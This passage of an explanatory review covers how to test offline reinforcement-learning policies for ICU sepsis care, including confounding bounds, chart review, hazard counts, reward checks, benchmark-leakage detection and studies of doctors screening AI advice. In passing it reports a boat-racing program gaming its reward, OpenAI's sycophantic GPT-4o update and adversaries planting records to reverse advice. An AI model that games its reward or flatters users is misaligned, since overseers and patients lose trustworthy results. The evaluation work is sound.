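These methods assume that the records contain everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome. *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding* (Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues, 2019) instead assumes a limit on how strongly an unrecorded factor could have influenced the doctors' choices, and calculates the lowest value the new policy could have within that limit.

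A simplified example shows the idea. Suppose 100 patients with equal weights match a new policy and 70 of them survive, compared with 60% under the doctors. Now suppose an unrecorded factor could make each weight wrong by a factor of up to 1.5 in either direction. In the worst case, the survivors count for too much and the deaths for too little, and the corrected survival rate is:

(70 / 1.5) / (70 / 1.5 + 30 × 1.5) = 51%

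In the best case it is 84%, so the new policy could be better or worse than the doctors. With a factor of 1.2, the range is 62% to 77%, and the policy still looks better. The advantage holds up to a factor of about 1.25.

If hidden factors affect every decision, the errors multiply, so an error of a factor of 1.2 at each of 13 decisions becomes a factor of 10.7 over the whole stay. In the example, an error of less than 2% per decision would be enough to cast doubt on the advantage. Namkoong and colleagues conclude that one can almost always question an off-policy evaluation when confounding affects every decision.

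"Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding" gets more useful bounds on a policy's performance by assuming that hidden confounding affects only one decision. Its example is whether to give antibiotics when a sepsis patient arrives. An undiagnosed heart condition could delay the diagnosis of sepsis and also make death more likely. The paper assumes that trained staff then follow standard protocols based on recorded measurements. In simulations of sepsis and autism treatment, the method identified conclusions that hidden confounding could overturn and others that withstood a meaningful amount of it.

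Doctors have to judge what limit on the unrecorded factor is plausible, because it cannot be determined from the records. They must also judge whether the factor affects only one decision. That assumption would be hard to defend for vasopressors, which doctors adjust throughout a stay.

Rhee's study shows how a result can pass a confounding check and still be unreliable. The reward depended on a disability score three months after the stroke, with a penalty if the patient got worse in the first days. Fitted Q-evaluation scored the learned policy 0.0101 higher than the doctors, a gain that looked statistically secure (p = 0.0002) but was equivalent to only about 0.06 of a point on a disability scale from 0 to 6. Rhee used an approximate conversion to calculate an E-value of 18, which means that an unrecorded factor would need a very strong link to both treatment and outcome, with a risk ratio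 of about 18 for each, to explain the gain away.

Rhee then predicted each patient's disability from information available before treatment and rewarded only the difference between the actual and predicted scores. After a similar correction to the early penalty, the gain fell to 0.0025, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.007. For disability after one year, the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. Rhee argues that the original reward partly measured how ill patients were at the start, and that the evaluation wrongly counted this as an effect of treatment.

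The one-year comparison is especially informative because the two versions of the final reward differ only in the prediction that Rhee subtracted. Patients start out equally ill whichever policy treats them, so in a sound evaluation, subtracting the prediction should lower both policies' values by the same amount and leave the difference between them unchanged. The difference disappeared, which suggests an error in the estimated values but does not show exactly where it is.

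Rhee estimates that the check's subtraction could remove up to 27% of a real effect. The p-values also make the results look more certain than they are, because they treat 15 evaluations on overlapping data as independent. The problem had only two decisions, and 98.3% of the patient information stayed the same between them, so the results are weak evidence about long stays in intensive care. Rhee drew a six-step checklist from this work, but no one has yet validated it on other data.

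### Reviewing individual records and patients

When an estimate depends on a few patients, experts can read those patients' charts. In *Interpretable Off-Policy Evaluation in Reinforcement Learning by Highlighting Influential Transitions*, Gottesman, Futoma and colleagues (2020) calculate how much the estimate would change if each observation were removed, then use a set of rules to choose which observations to show to experts. The calculation is exact for importance sampling and two kinds of fitted Q-evaluation.

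Suppose, in the earlier example with 25 usable patients, that the patient with a weight of 20 survived, as did 18 of the other 24. The estimated survival rate is 38/44, or 86%. Without the heavily weighted patient, it is 75%, and if that patient actually died and the chart is wrong, the correct estimate is 41%. A doctor who reviews the chart might also notice that it shows a dose the patient never received, or that a treatment outside the model explains the recovery. The researchers tested their method on simulations and real intensive-care data, and report that it can reveal an evaluation's limitations and make the evaluation more robust.

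Errors spread thinly over many records are harder to find this way. If a hospital fails to record 30% of the deaths on one treatment, there may be no single record with much influence. An adversary can also avoid attention by altering many ordinary-looking records instead of a few extreme ones.

Reviewers can also simulate what would have happened to a particular patient under the new policy. *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models* (2019) proposes a way to do this. A Gumbel-max model represents chance by drawing a random number for each possible outcome and adding it to the logarithm of that outcome's probability. The outcome with the highest total occurs. To replay a patient's history, the model uses random numbers consistent with what happened and changes only the treatment.

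Suppose 60% of similar patients die on dose A and 40% on dose B, and a patient on A died. The model estimates that she would have had a one in three chance of surviving on B, rather than 60%, because her death on A is evidence of bad luck. Experts can then read the charts of patients whose simulated outcomes differ most from the real ones. If one of these patients was already dying and the doctors had stopped treatment, a predicted survival suggests that the model lacks important information.

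The records cannot confirm the simulated history, because no patient receives both treatments. Death rates of 60% on A and 40% on B are also consistent with everyone who died on A surviving on B. Without the model's assumption about luck, the patient's chance of being saved could be anywhere from one third to 100%. The method also relies on accurate death rates for both treatments, so confounding can affect every simulated history. The method is more useful for choosing which charts to read than for proving that the policy would have saved someone.

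### Counting hazards that clinicians have defined in advance

Clinicians can also decide beforehand which advice is unsafe and count how often the policy gives it. This avoids having to estimate what would have happened under a different treatment. Festor, Jia and colleagues did this for the AI Clinician in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They used expert opinion and published research to define four hazards, two of too little treatment and two of too much. The table shows how often the doctors' own decisions met each definition. Central venous pressure is the pressure in the large veins near the heart, a rough guide to how much fluid is in the circulation.

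| Hazard | Situation | Decisions in this situation | Share that met the definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor and little or no fluid | Mean blood pressure below 55 | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| Maximum vasopressor dose | Mean blood pressure above 95 | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| No fluid | Mean blood pressure of 55 or less and low central venous pressure | 661 | 53.8% |
| Maximum fluid dose | Mean blood pressure of 75 or more, over 10 litres of fluid accumulated and high central venous pressure | 9,409 | 37.4% |

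Over 984,269 decision points, the doctors made 21,489 hazardous decisions and the AI Clinician recommended 20,079. Because there is no agreed threshold for high or low blood pressure, Festor and colleagues repeated the comparison with a range of thresholds. The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous recommendations than the doctors on three of the four hazards, and the difference on the third hazard in the table was not statistically significant.

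The team then retrained the system with a penalty of 30 points for each hazardous decision, which reduced the count to 18,929. The retrained system recommended low vasopressor doses more often, possibly to avoid leaving low blood pressure untreated. But the system was trained to avoid the same four hazards that were counted, so the lower count does not show that it became safer in other ways. A better test would count hazards that were not used in training.

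Off-policy evaluation valued the original system at 99.5, the retrained one at 90 and the doctors at 0. These figures are as suspect as the optimistic estimates of Gottesman's group. If survival earns 100 points, 99.5 implies that almost nobody would die.

Some decisions that met the definitions of a hazardous decision may have been correct. The doctors more often left low blood pressure untreated in patients with less organ failure, perhaps because those patients were otherwise fairly well. The data probably included some dying patients, although the researchers had tried to exclude them. Patients with certain brain haemorrhages may need high blood pressure. Festor and colleagues did not check whether the hazardous decisions led to worse outcomes.

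A hospital can detect a shift by repeating the hazard counts each time it retrains the policy. An import error that made the system advise huge vasopressor doses would probably show up at once. But clinicians can count only the hazards they have thought of. If an adversary reversed the advice for a rare complication, and both the original and the reversed dose were normally safe, none of these four rules would detect the change.

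*Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* (2026) describes a "counterfactual clinical audit" that changes a patient's measurements in a controlled way and compares the policy's response with sepsis guidelines. For example, a tester could lower the recorded blood pressure from 70 to 50 and see whether the advised vasopressor dose rises. A policy that had learned from dying patients' records to reduce the dose as blood pressure fell would fail this test, even if it predicted the doctors' decisions well. The paper argues that standard measures, including fitted Q-evaluation, cannot detect such failures.

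These audits can test a policy in situations that the records rarely contain. But they may also create simulated patients who could not exist, because a real fall in blood pressure usually changes other measurements too. A policy that departs from the guidelines is also not necessarily wrong.

### Checking the reward

Developers can also look for errors in the reward itself. The spiky-corruption detector of Mancuso and colleagues, described earlier, flags states whose rewards differ too sharply from those of similar states. In its test grids, rewards rise gradually from 6 near the start to 10 at the goal, but a few squares show 11 when their true value is 6. One of these squares is next to a 7. Adjacent squares may differ by at most 1, so the difference of 4 is a violation. Running the detector on uncorrupted rewards did not reduce the final score.

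In a hospital, the method might find a small group of patients whose survival rate is impossibly high because of one faulty import. It would be less likely to detect that deaths were missing for every patient on a treatment, since similar patients would all have inflated rewards. The rewards of neighbouring states also limit what a suspicious state's true reward could be. Mancuso and colleagues suggest that these limits could help a supervisor decide which states to check by hand, but they did not test this.

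Comparing the observed reward with a measure kept out of training can reveal broader errors. In the test grids, the policy trained on corrupted rewards had a higher observed reward than the one trained on clean rewards, but a lower true reward. A developer who saw only the observed reward would have chosen the worse policy.

Outside a simulation, the true reward is not available, but checking a second outcome can help detect a shifted policy. Rhee trained policies on disability and then examined whether the drugs reduced further strokes, which is their main purpose. In 32,583 patients, none of the treatment comparisons showed a statistically significant reduction. This result does not support the learned policy's apparent gain, though it does not prove that the drugs made no difference.

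A second measure is useful only if it does not share the reward's faults. In OpenAI's test of the GPT-4o update, the clicks did share them. Repeated use also makes a measure less reliable. If a developer compares 20 equally good versions and keeps the one with the highest score, that score will be nearly two standard errors too high on average, and a fresh test will usually give a lower score.

### Detecting leaked questions

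A language model's test score can also be misleading if test questions leaked into its training data (benchmark leakage). Most detectors look for the unusually high probability that a model often gives to text leaked into its initial training. This sign may be missing when the leak happens during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful answers without training the model to reproduce a text. Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training for Large Language Models*, look instead for signs that the model has settled on one way of solving a question.

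Their method, Self-Critique, first asks the model to answer the question. It then shows the model its own answer and asks for a different solution. For both answers, the method measures the model's uncertainty at each token:

entropy = − sum of [ p × ln p ]

Here p is the probability of each possible next token. Two equally likely tokens give an entropy of 0.69, while probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 give 0.06. If the two answers have very similar entropy patterns, the model may be repeating a solution it learned in training. The method also lowers the similarity score when the answers differ in length, multiplying it by 0.8 if one has 400 tokens and the other 500.

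To test this, Tao and colleagues added half the questions from two years of the AIME mathematics competition to a larger set of training problems. They also used two sets of logic puzzles. They measured success by the chance that a detector scores a leaked question higher than a clean one, so guessing would give 0.50. Self-Critique averaged 0.70 on a Qwen model and 0.64 on a DeepSeek model. Three detectors based only on the probability of the text averaged between 0.42 and 0.53.

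This signal is real but weak. Even on the Qwen model, the detector would rank a leaked question below a clean one about 30% of the time. Each year's AIME has only 30 questions, 15 leaked and 15 clean in this test, so the 95% confidence interval for each year's result of 0.72 runs from roughly 0.53 to 0.90.

Self-Critique worked less well when questions had also leaked during initial training. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, it improved when the researchers kept only the questions with the least sign of earlier leakage. The method needs the model's token probabilities, although those of the three most likely tokens are nearly enough. Its results can suggest that a score is unreliable, but they can't show whether the model's advice is harmful or its answer keys were wrong.

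### Matching the check to the error

No single check covers every kind of error, so the choice depends on what might have gone wrong.

| Possible error | Checks that may reveal it | Checks that may miss it |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise in outcomes | Wide confidence intervals, or advice that changes when the policy learns from a new sample | A single estimate of the policy's value |
| Deaths missing for one treatment | Comparison with a death register | Off-policy evaluation, spiky-corruption detection |
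| Overrated treatments with few records | Effective sample size, deliberately bad policies | The policy's own value estimates |
| Confounding | Confounding bounds, chart review, guideline audits | Effective sample size, or any evaluation that assumes complete records |
| Wrong answer keys | Independent checks of the keys, tests with verified answers | Observed reward, Self-Critique |
| Approval of harmful advice | Direct review of the advice, later outcomes | User ratings, general tests |
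| Planted records about a rare condition | Chart review within the affected group | The policy's average value |
| Benchmark leakage | New test questions, Self-Critique | The score on the leaked test |

The harm from planted records is hard to detect from averages, even under ideal conditions. In the earlier example, reversing the advice for a complication that affects 1% of patients lowered overall survival by 0.4 percentage points. With 10,000 patients and a survival rate of 79%, the standard error of the overall rate is also about 0.4 points, so the loss would be no larger than typical chance variation. With 25 usable patients, the standard error would be about 8 points. If the evaluation used the altered records, the harmful advice would appear to improve survival.

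Simple checks of the data can sometimes reveal errors that a sophisticated evaluation misses. If an import error swapped all deaths and survivals, off-policy evaluation would rate the most harmful policies highest. But the sepsis records would then show a mortality of 79% instead of 21%, which anyone familiar with the hospital should notice.

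## Telling a wrong policy from one that has found a real pattern

A policy whose advice surprises doctors may have learned from bad data, or it may have found a real pattern that experts did not expect. Checking for one particular fault cannot establish which is true. The advice is right only if the policy would still do better than the doctors after accounting for everything that makes its estimated value differ from the results it would have in use.

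### Three gaps between the estimate and the result

The difference between a policy's estimated value and its true value in use is the sum of three gaps:

estimated value − true value in use = estimation gap + reward gap + deployment gap

- The estimation gap is the estimate minus the observed reward that the policy would really collect in the setting the records came from. Too few records or confounding can cause it.
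- The reward gap is that observed reward minus the true reward in the same setting.
- The deployment gap is the true reward in that setting minus the true reward where people use the policy.

Suppose a hospital's records suggest that 85% of sepsis patients would survive under a new policy, compared with 79% under its doctors. A second hospital is thinking of adopting the policy.

| | New policy | Doctors |
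|---|---|---|
| Survival estimated from the records | 85% | 79% |
| Survival the first hospital would record | 82% | 79% |
| Survival there, counting deaths at home | 80% | 78% |
| Survival in the second hospital | 77% | 78% |

The policy loses 3 points to confounding, 2 to unrecorded deaths and 3 because nurses in the second hospital measure blood pressure less often. The doctors lose only 1 point, so the policy's apparent 6-point lead becomes a 1-point deficit. If the doctors had also lost 8 points, the policy would still be 6 ahead. The comparison therefore depends on how much more the policy loses than its alternatives.

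### A boat that found a real pattern in the wrong reward

The boat-racing program mentioned earlier, which circled in a lagoon instead of finishing, had almost no estimation or deployment gap. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the game awards points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed the score would reflect how well a player raced. The program timed its circles so that it reached three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more than human players on average.

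The program had found a real pattern, since the targets do reappear and circling earns more reward than racing. More games would only have confirmed this. The error lay entirely in the gap between the reward and the intended goal, which someone can detect by checking a different result, such as whether the boat finished the race.

Google DeepMind (2020) describes the points for targets as a shaping reward, an extra reward for steps towards a goal. Shaping rewards can change which policy is best unless they are "potential-based", meaning that each position has a number and the reward for a move is the change in that number. If the number is the distance along the course in metres, a boat earns 50 for moving forward 50 metres and loses 50 for going back. Ignoring discounting, it then earns nothing for a full circle. If each target is instead worth 10 points and nothing is deducted for going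 back, a circle that hits three targets earns 30.

### A true pattern that was dangerous to act on

In the mid-1990s, researchers tried to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) recounts that one method learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

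Asthma patients with pneumonia did die less often than average, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. If a hospital had sent them home because their predicted risk was low, they would have lost the treatment that kept it low, and their actual risk would have been much higher.

This model accurately predicted deaths under existing care, but it was not a policy. In a later talk, *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, Caruana (2022) called such a model good for health insurers but in need of repair before anyone used it to choose treatment. A policy built on it would have had a large estimation gap, because the records contained few asthma patients treated at home. If 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 20% would die at home, a test on more patients from the same hospitals would still give 5%.

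The project's most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset, when comparing a patient who died with one who survived, a network gave the patient who died a higher risk 86% of the time, compared with 77% for logistic regression, a simpler method. The project still chose logistic regression because, although the researchers knew several ways to correct the asthma error in a network, they could not tell what else it had learned. It might, for example, have rated pregnant women as low-risk because they also receive aggressive treatment.

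Caruana and colleagues later used data on 14,199 patients from the same project to train a model that people can read term by term. It contained the asthma pattern and also gave lower risks to patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. They suspected that these patients also got earlier and more aggressive care, but had not confirmed it.

### A strange move in a game with an exact reward

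In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 at Go. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* puts the chance of move 37 in the second game at 1 in 10,000. This was AlphaGo's own estimate of how likely a player was to choose the move, according to a speaker quoted by Google Arts & Culture, so it measures how unusual the move was, not how good.

The three gaps could hardly arise for AlphaGo. The rules of Go determine exactly who wins, so the observed reward was the true reward, and the match used the same rules as training. AlphaGo first learned from expert games and then played thousands of games against versions of itself, so it could try moves that no expert had played and see whether they led to wins. A system trained on hospital records cannot test new actions this way.

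AlphaGo won the second game, but a win is weak evidence that a particular move was good. AI Sensei's later analysis, *AlphaGo vs Lee Sedol (Game 2)* (2019), is more useful. It reports that KataGo, another Go program, would have made one exchange first and then played the same move. KataGo's agreement is a separate check on the move, though KataGo also learned by playing against itself, so the two programs could share a mistake.

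AlphaGo could still make mistakes even though its reward was exact. In the fourth game, Lee Sedol made a move that Google DeepMind says had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played, and he won.

### Patterns that predict well but may be artefacts

The asthma pattern made sense once doctors explained it, but some patterns predict well on new data even though nobody can explain them. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues showed this with image classifiers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019). They made changes to photographs that people would hardly notice but that caused a neural network to mistake a dog for a cat. They then labelled each altered photograph with the network's mistaken answer and trained a new network on them. The labels looked wrong to people, yet the new network classified ordinary photographs far better than chance. The alterations therefore carried real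 information that helps distinguish cats from dogs.

Buckner, a philosopher, argued in *Understanding adversarial examples requires a theory of artefacts for deep learning* (2020) that a network's successful predictions don't show what kind of pattern it has found. The pattern may be a feature of the world that people cannot see, or an artefact, a by-product of how the network processes its data. Whether to rely on the pattern depends on which of these it is.

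Some patterns in medical records have a similar problem. In the pneumonia data, patients had a lower risk if nobody had measured their blood urea nitrogen, which can indicate kidney damage. Caruana and colleagues suggest that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The pattern would predict well in any hospital with the same habit but would disappear in one that tested everyone, where a policy that relied on it would have a deployment gap.

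### Whether to start vasopressin earlier

The best current example of an undecided case is when to add vasopressin in septic shock. Doctors usually raise blood pressure with norepinephrine first and may then add vasopressin, which works in a different way. No randomised trial has established the right time to add it.

In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock* (OVISS), Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They used records of 3,608 patients from five California hospitals for training and 10,217 patients from 227 other American hospitals for external testing. The policy would have given vasopressin to 87% of the external patients, while doctors gave it to 31%. It would have started the drug in patients with less organ failure, at a median norepinephrine dose of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared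 with 0.37 for doctors. Its median start would have been 4 hours after shock began, compared with 5 for doctors.

In each hour, a patient's care either matched the policy or differed from it. After adjustment for recorded differences between patients, the odds of death in hospital were 19% lower when care matched (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). If 41% of patients died when care differed, about the overall death rate in the external data, then roughly 36% would have died when care matched. Importance sampling also favoured the policy.

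Other evidence makes the advice plausible. International guidelines already suggest adding vasopressin when blood pressure stays low despite low to moderate doses of norepinephrine. Patients in septic shock often have too little natural vasopressin. In VASST, an earlier randomised trial, patients with less severe shock seemed to benefit more, although the difference could easily have been chance (p = 0.10).

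However, *OVISS*, a review by the intensive care website The Bottom Line, notes that earlier randomised trials of vasopressin found no significant reduction in deaths. Those trials did not test this policy's timing, so they do not refute it, but they make a large benefit less likely.

Confounding is the main objection. Kalimouttou and colleagues calculated an E-value of only 1.46, so a fairly weak hidden factor could explain the result away. The formula for a risk ratio R above 1 is:

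E = R + √(R × (R − 1))

When deaths are common, the square root of the odds ratio roughly approximates the risk ratio. The square root of 0.81 is 0.90, and its inverse is 1.11, which gives an E-value of 1.46. The same calculation for the upper end of the confidence interval gives 1.27, so a weaker hidden factor could make the result statistically insignificant.

One possible explanation for the apparent benefit is how soon doctors removed the source of the infection, for example by draining an abscess. The data did not record this timing. Suppose doctors did this promptly for 60% of patients whose care matched the policy and 40% of the others. If deaths were about 1.7 times as common without prompt removal, this difference alone would produce the whole apparent benefit. Rhee's stroke result had an E-value of 18 and still largely disappeared when he corrected the reward, so even a high E-value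 would not have been conclusive.

Kalimouttou and colleagues also looked for effects that should not exist, such as a link between receiving care that matched the policy's recommendation and dying in an odd or an even time block. They found no significant link, but the odds ratio was 1.17 (interval 0.94 to 1.44), so the test could not exclude a false effect as large as the claimed benefit.

The result also depended on choices in the analysis. With a discount factor of 0.95 instead of 0.99, the odds ratio was 0.91 and no longer significant. The benefit was also not significant with two-hour time steps or with equal weights on the parts of the reward. Adding hospital characteristics in the largest dataset gave an odds ratio of 0.87, with an interval from 0.75 to 1.01. All the odds ratios reported for these checks favour the policy, but the evidence is weaker than the main result suggests.

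The reward is also questionable. According to The Bottom Line, a patient earned 1 point for each hour of survival, earned more for improvements such as less organ failure, and lost 20 points for dying. Leaving aside the points for improvements, a patient who left intensive care after 24 hours would score the same as one who died there after 44 hours, because 44 − 20 = 24. With the study's discount of 1% per hour, the patient who died would score slightly more, about 22.8 points against 21.4. This is similar to the earlier example, in which a system earned more by stalling than by finishing. A poor reward alone would not produce the lower mortality, because the researchers also compared deaths directly, but it could have led training away from a better policy.

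The data also contain few cases that match the policy's recommendations. The policy recommended vasopressin for 2,362 patients whose doctors also gave it, but only 14% of them got it in the recommended hour. The Bottom Line adds that the learning method could, without penalty, choose actions that no doctor had taken in a similar situation.

The intensive care doctor Natalie Achamallah comments in CHEST Physician's *Study shows earlier vasopressin initiation for sepsis reduced in-hospital mortality* that OVISS does not show that reinforcement learning makes these decisions better than clinicians. She is right, but the article's headline goes too far, because the study found an association and did not change anyone's treatment. Kalimouttou and colleagues want randomised trials before doctors use the policy, and the study gives a good reason to run one.

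### "Experts find it strange, so it is wrong"

People often reject a policy with an argument of this kind:

1. Experts judge this kind of decision reliably.
2. Experts find the policy's advice strange.
3. Advice that reliable judges find strange is probably wrong.
4. The advice is therefore probably wrong.

The first premise is doubtful for difficult sepsis cases, where advice that one doctor finds strange may be what another would have done. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked critical care doctors to choose among 14 to 16 treatments for each of several complex patients. Without AI advice, the doctors chose an average of 7.7 different treatments per patient. Only 47% of their choices were among those that a panel of five specialists had rated best.

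A defender of the argument can reply that doctors agree more about what is dangerous than about what is best. There is some evidence for this. In a pilot of simulated sepsis cases for *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, doctors' judgements matched the intended "safe" and "unsafe" labels 93% of the time. The first premise is therefore stronger for extreme doses than for small adjustments.

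The third premise fails if good discoveries look strange too. Suppose a policy departs from usual care in 100 situations and is right in 10 of them. Experts find 81 of the 90 errors strange, but also 6 of the 10 improvements. Of the 87 strange recommendations, 7% are right, compared with 10% of all the departures. The experts' surprise is therefore little extra evidence of error, and most of the doubt comes from assuming that the policy is usually wrong when it departs from usual care. If it were right in 90 of the 100 situations, and experts found the same proportions of errors and improvements strange, 86% of the strange recommendations would be right.

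Surprise is still a good reason to investigate. The pneumonia researchers found a dangerous error by looking into a result that surprised them, while OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update after setting aside testers' sense that something was off.

### "Its estimated value is higher, so it is right"

Supporters of a policy often argue in the other direction:

1. The policy's estimated value is higher than the doctors'.
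2. The difference between the estimates is close to the difference between the true values in use.
3. The policy with the higher true value in use is better.
4. The policy is therefore better than the doctors.

The second premise assumes that the three gaps are small or nearly equal for the policy and the doctors. A large dataset and a narrow confidence interval don't establish this, because they address only chance. Some errors in the records affect both estimates and cancel out, but confounding usually distorts the policy's estimate more. The doctors' estimate describes what happened to their patients, while the policy's describes what would have happened under other treatment. Developers also search for the policy with the highest estimate, which favours policies whose estimates are too high because of these errors.

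Even if all the premises are true, the conclusion applies only to the average patient. Sivaraman and colleagues evaluated an AI system on the records of 6,928 sepsis patients. Its policy scored 2.97 points higher than the doctors on a scale that combined survival with changes in organ failure (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 4.61). But among patients for whom the plausible treatments varied widely, it scored 1.43 points lower than the doctors. That deficit could be due to chance, but the system did significantly worse with these patients than with the others. Its results were similarly poor for patients with abnormal readings in many organ systems.

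The specialist panel provided a separate check on six complex patients. A doctor who always followed the system's single recommendation would have chosen one of the best-rated treatments 32% of the time, compared with 47% for unaided doctors. A hospital that relied on the overall score would therefore get worse advice in the cases where doctors most want help.

### Tests from weakest to strongest

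Since neither argument settles the matter, a surprising policy needs further tests.

The quickest test is to remove the suspect feature, retrain the policy and see whether its advice changes. This shows what the advice depends on, but not whether it is right. Other features can carry the same information. The pneumonia data included wheezing and chronic lung disease as well as asthma, so a model without the asthma feature might still have rated many asthma patients as low-risk. If the pattern is real and useful, removing the feature can also make the policy worse.

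Testing a policy on data from other sites can expose patterns that are due to chance or to one hospital's way of keeping records. OVISS passed this test in three outside datasets. But hospitals often treat patients in similar ways. If they all send asthma patients with pneumonia to intensive care, the misleading pattern will appear in every dataset.

An independent outcome measure can reveal a reward gap, as the finishing line does for the boat. In OVISS, care that matched the policy was associated with 53% lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, such as dialysis, but with no difference in the odds of needing a ventilator. The kidney result could confirm the benefit, because vasopressin may help the kidneys filter blood. But according to The Bottom Line, randomised trials found little improvement in kidney function, so such a large difference may mean that patients whose care matched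 the policy were healthier to begin with.

In silent running, the policy receives data from current patients and makes recommendations that the doctors treating them do not see. Researchers can then see whether readings arrive on time, how often values are missing, and how often the policy gives advice that clinicians consider dangerous. These checks reveal part of the deployment gap that old records can't. But because nobody follows the advice, silent running can't show whether the advice would help patients.

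A randomised trial is the strongest test because chance decides which patients or hospitals get the policy, so hidden factors such as early drainage of an abscess are likely to be similar in both groups. If the trial measures the outcomes that matter, in hospitals like those that will use the policy, it addresses all three gaps. Its results can contradict promising earlier evidence. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) mentions a kidney injury alert that did well on past records but made outcomes worse in real use.

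Trials are expensive because they need many patients. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in mortality from 41% to 36%, researchers would need about 1,500 patients in each group. If doctors followed the advice only half the time and this halved the benefit, they would need about 6,000 in each group. A trial of that size could still miss serious harm to a subgroup that made up 1% of patients, and its result might no longer apply after usual care changed.

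### The AI Clinician's hospital studies

The developers of the AI Clinician have planned two studies in English hospitals. Imperial College London's *AI Clinician XP1* (2022) is the protocol for the first. In this study the system ran silently in two NHS trusts (groups of public hospitals), according to the plan in *Passive Evaluation in Operational Environment of the AI Clinician Decision Support System*, MedPath's copy of the trial registry entry. Off-duty intensive care doctors reviewed its advice on batches of patient data with the names removed.

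The second study, described in MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, would run the system in real time in four intensive care units and show its recommendations to senior doctors. The researchers would record whether the doctors agreed, whether they changed their prescriptions, and whether they would stop the recommended dose if a machine were about to give it automatically. They would also log missing data and technical failures. The study would exclude patients who were unlikely to survive 24 hours or whose doctors had decided to limit treatment, two groups whose records can make low doses appear to cause death.

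The second study could not show whether the system saves lives, because it had a target of only 64 participants and no randomised comparison group. It was meant to prepare for a large randomised trial. The MedPath entry lists the study as not yet recruiting. Another copy of the registry record, *AI Clinician XP2*, gives a planned completion date of June 2023, a last update in February 2023 and a status of "unknown". Neither study appears to have published results, so whether the AI Clinician's advice would help patients is about as unresolved as it was when its developers and critics debated it in 2019.

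### Whether doctors can filter the advice

Developers usually propose that a doctor check each recommendation, so the doctor is part of how the policy is deployed. A flawed policy could still be useful if doctors reject its bad advice and accept its good advice.

Festor and colleagues tested this in a simulated intensive care unit, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher as the nurse. Each of 38 doctors treated six patients and received four safe and two unsafe recommendations. The researchers had written all the advice but told the doctors it came from an AI system that had done well on past records.

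Doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones if a machine were about to carry them out. The figure for unsafe recommendations rises to 92% if it includes requests for a second opinion. If 5% of a system's recommendations were unsafe, stopping them at the 83% and 29% rates would reduce the unsafe share of those carried out to about 1.2%. Doctors would also stop between six and seven safe recommendations for every unsafe one.

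These rates may be too optimistic for subtler errors. The unsafe advice consisted of extreme doses, which Festor and colleagues acknowledge could have made it easier to catch. The doctors also had no other patients waiting. When the nurse, following a script, argued for the unsafe advice, two junior doctors who had rejected it changed their minds.

Explanations did not seem to help. Eye-tracking data from half the doctors showed that they looked at the AI screen 37% more often after unsafe advice than after safe advice. But they did not pay more attention to the system's explanations or go back to the patient's chart and monitor to find out what was wrong.

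Sivaraman and colleagues used advice that came from a real system and was often poor. They randomly assigned 228 American critical care doctors to see either a single recommendation, two or three options to consider, or one to three options to avoid. Each doctor also decided one case without advice.

Doctors who saw a single recommendation chose one of the best-rated treatments 56% of the time. This was much better than the 32% they would have reached by always following the system, but not significantly better than the 47% for unaided doctors. The rate was 48% for doctors who saw options to consider and 43% for those who saw options to avoid. The single recommendation led to significantly better decisions than the options to avoid, although the researchers had expected less direct advice to leave doctors more room to think.

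Doctors often adapted the single recommendation instead of accepting or rejecting it. When the advice was poor, 39% of their choices were close to it but not identical, such as the same amount of fluid with a different vasopressor plan. These choices were far more likely than treatments further from the advice to be among the best-rated. Some doctors wrote that the recommendation had made them think harder about the patient.

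Doctors did not reliably filter out poor advice. They chose exactly the recommended treatment in 27% of decisions when they saw the recommendation, compared with 8% when they had not seen it, and the increase was not significantly smaller when the advice was poor. Among doctors who saw options to avoid, a wrong warning against a good treatment reduced the share who chose it from 16% to 4%.

Both studies used expert opinion to decide which advice was good, so they can show whether doctors catch advice that other experts would reject, but not whether doctors recognise a real improvement that experts did not expect. A system that improves on current care must sometimes give advice that doctors would not have thought of, and they may have no explanation to help them tell it from an error. Festor and colleagues call this the "mysterious oracle dilemma". Doctors who stop 29% of ordinary safe advice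 would probably stop a larger share of advice that is unfamiliar but right. Researchers could measure the difference by presenting doctors with treatments that once surprised the profession but later proved better in randomised trials, choosing doctors who do not yet know the results.
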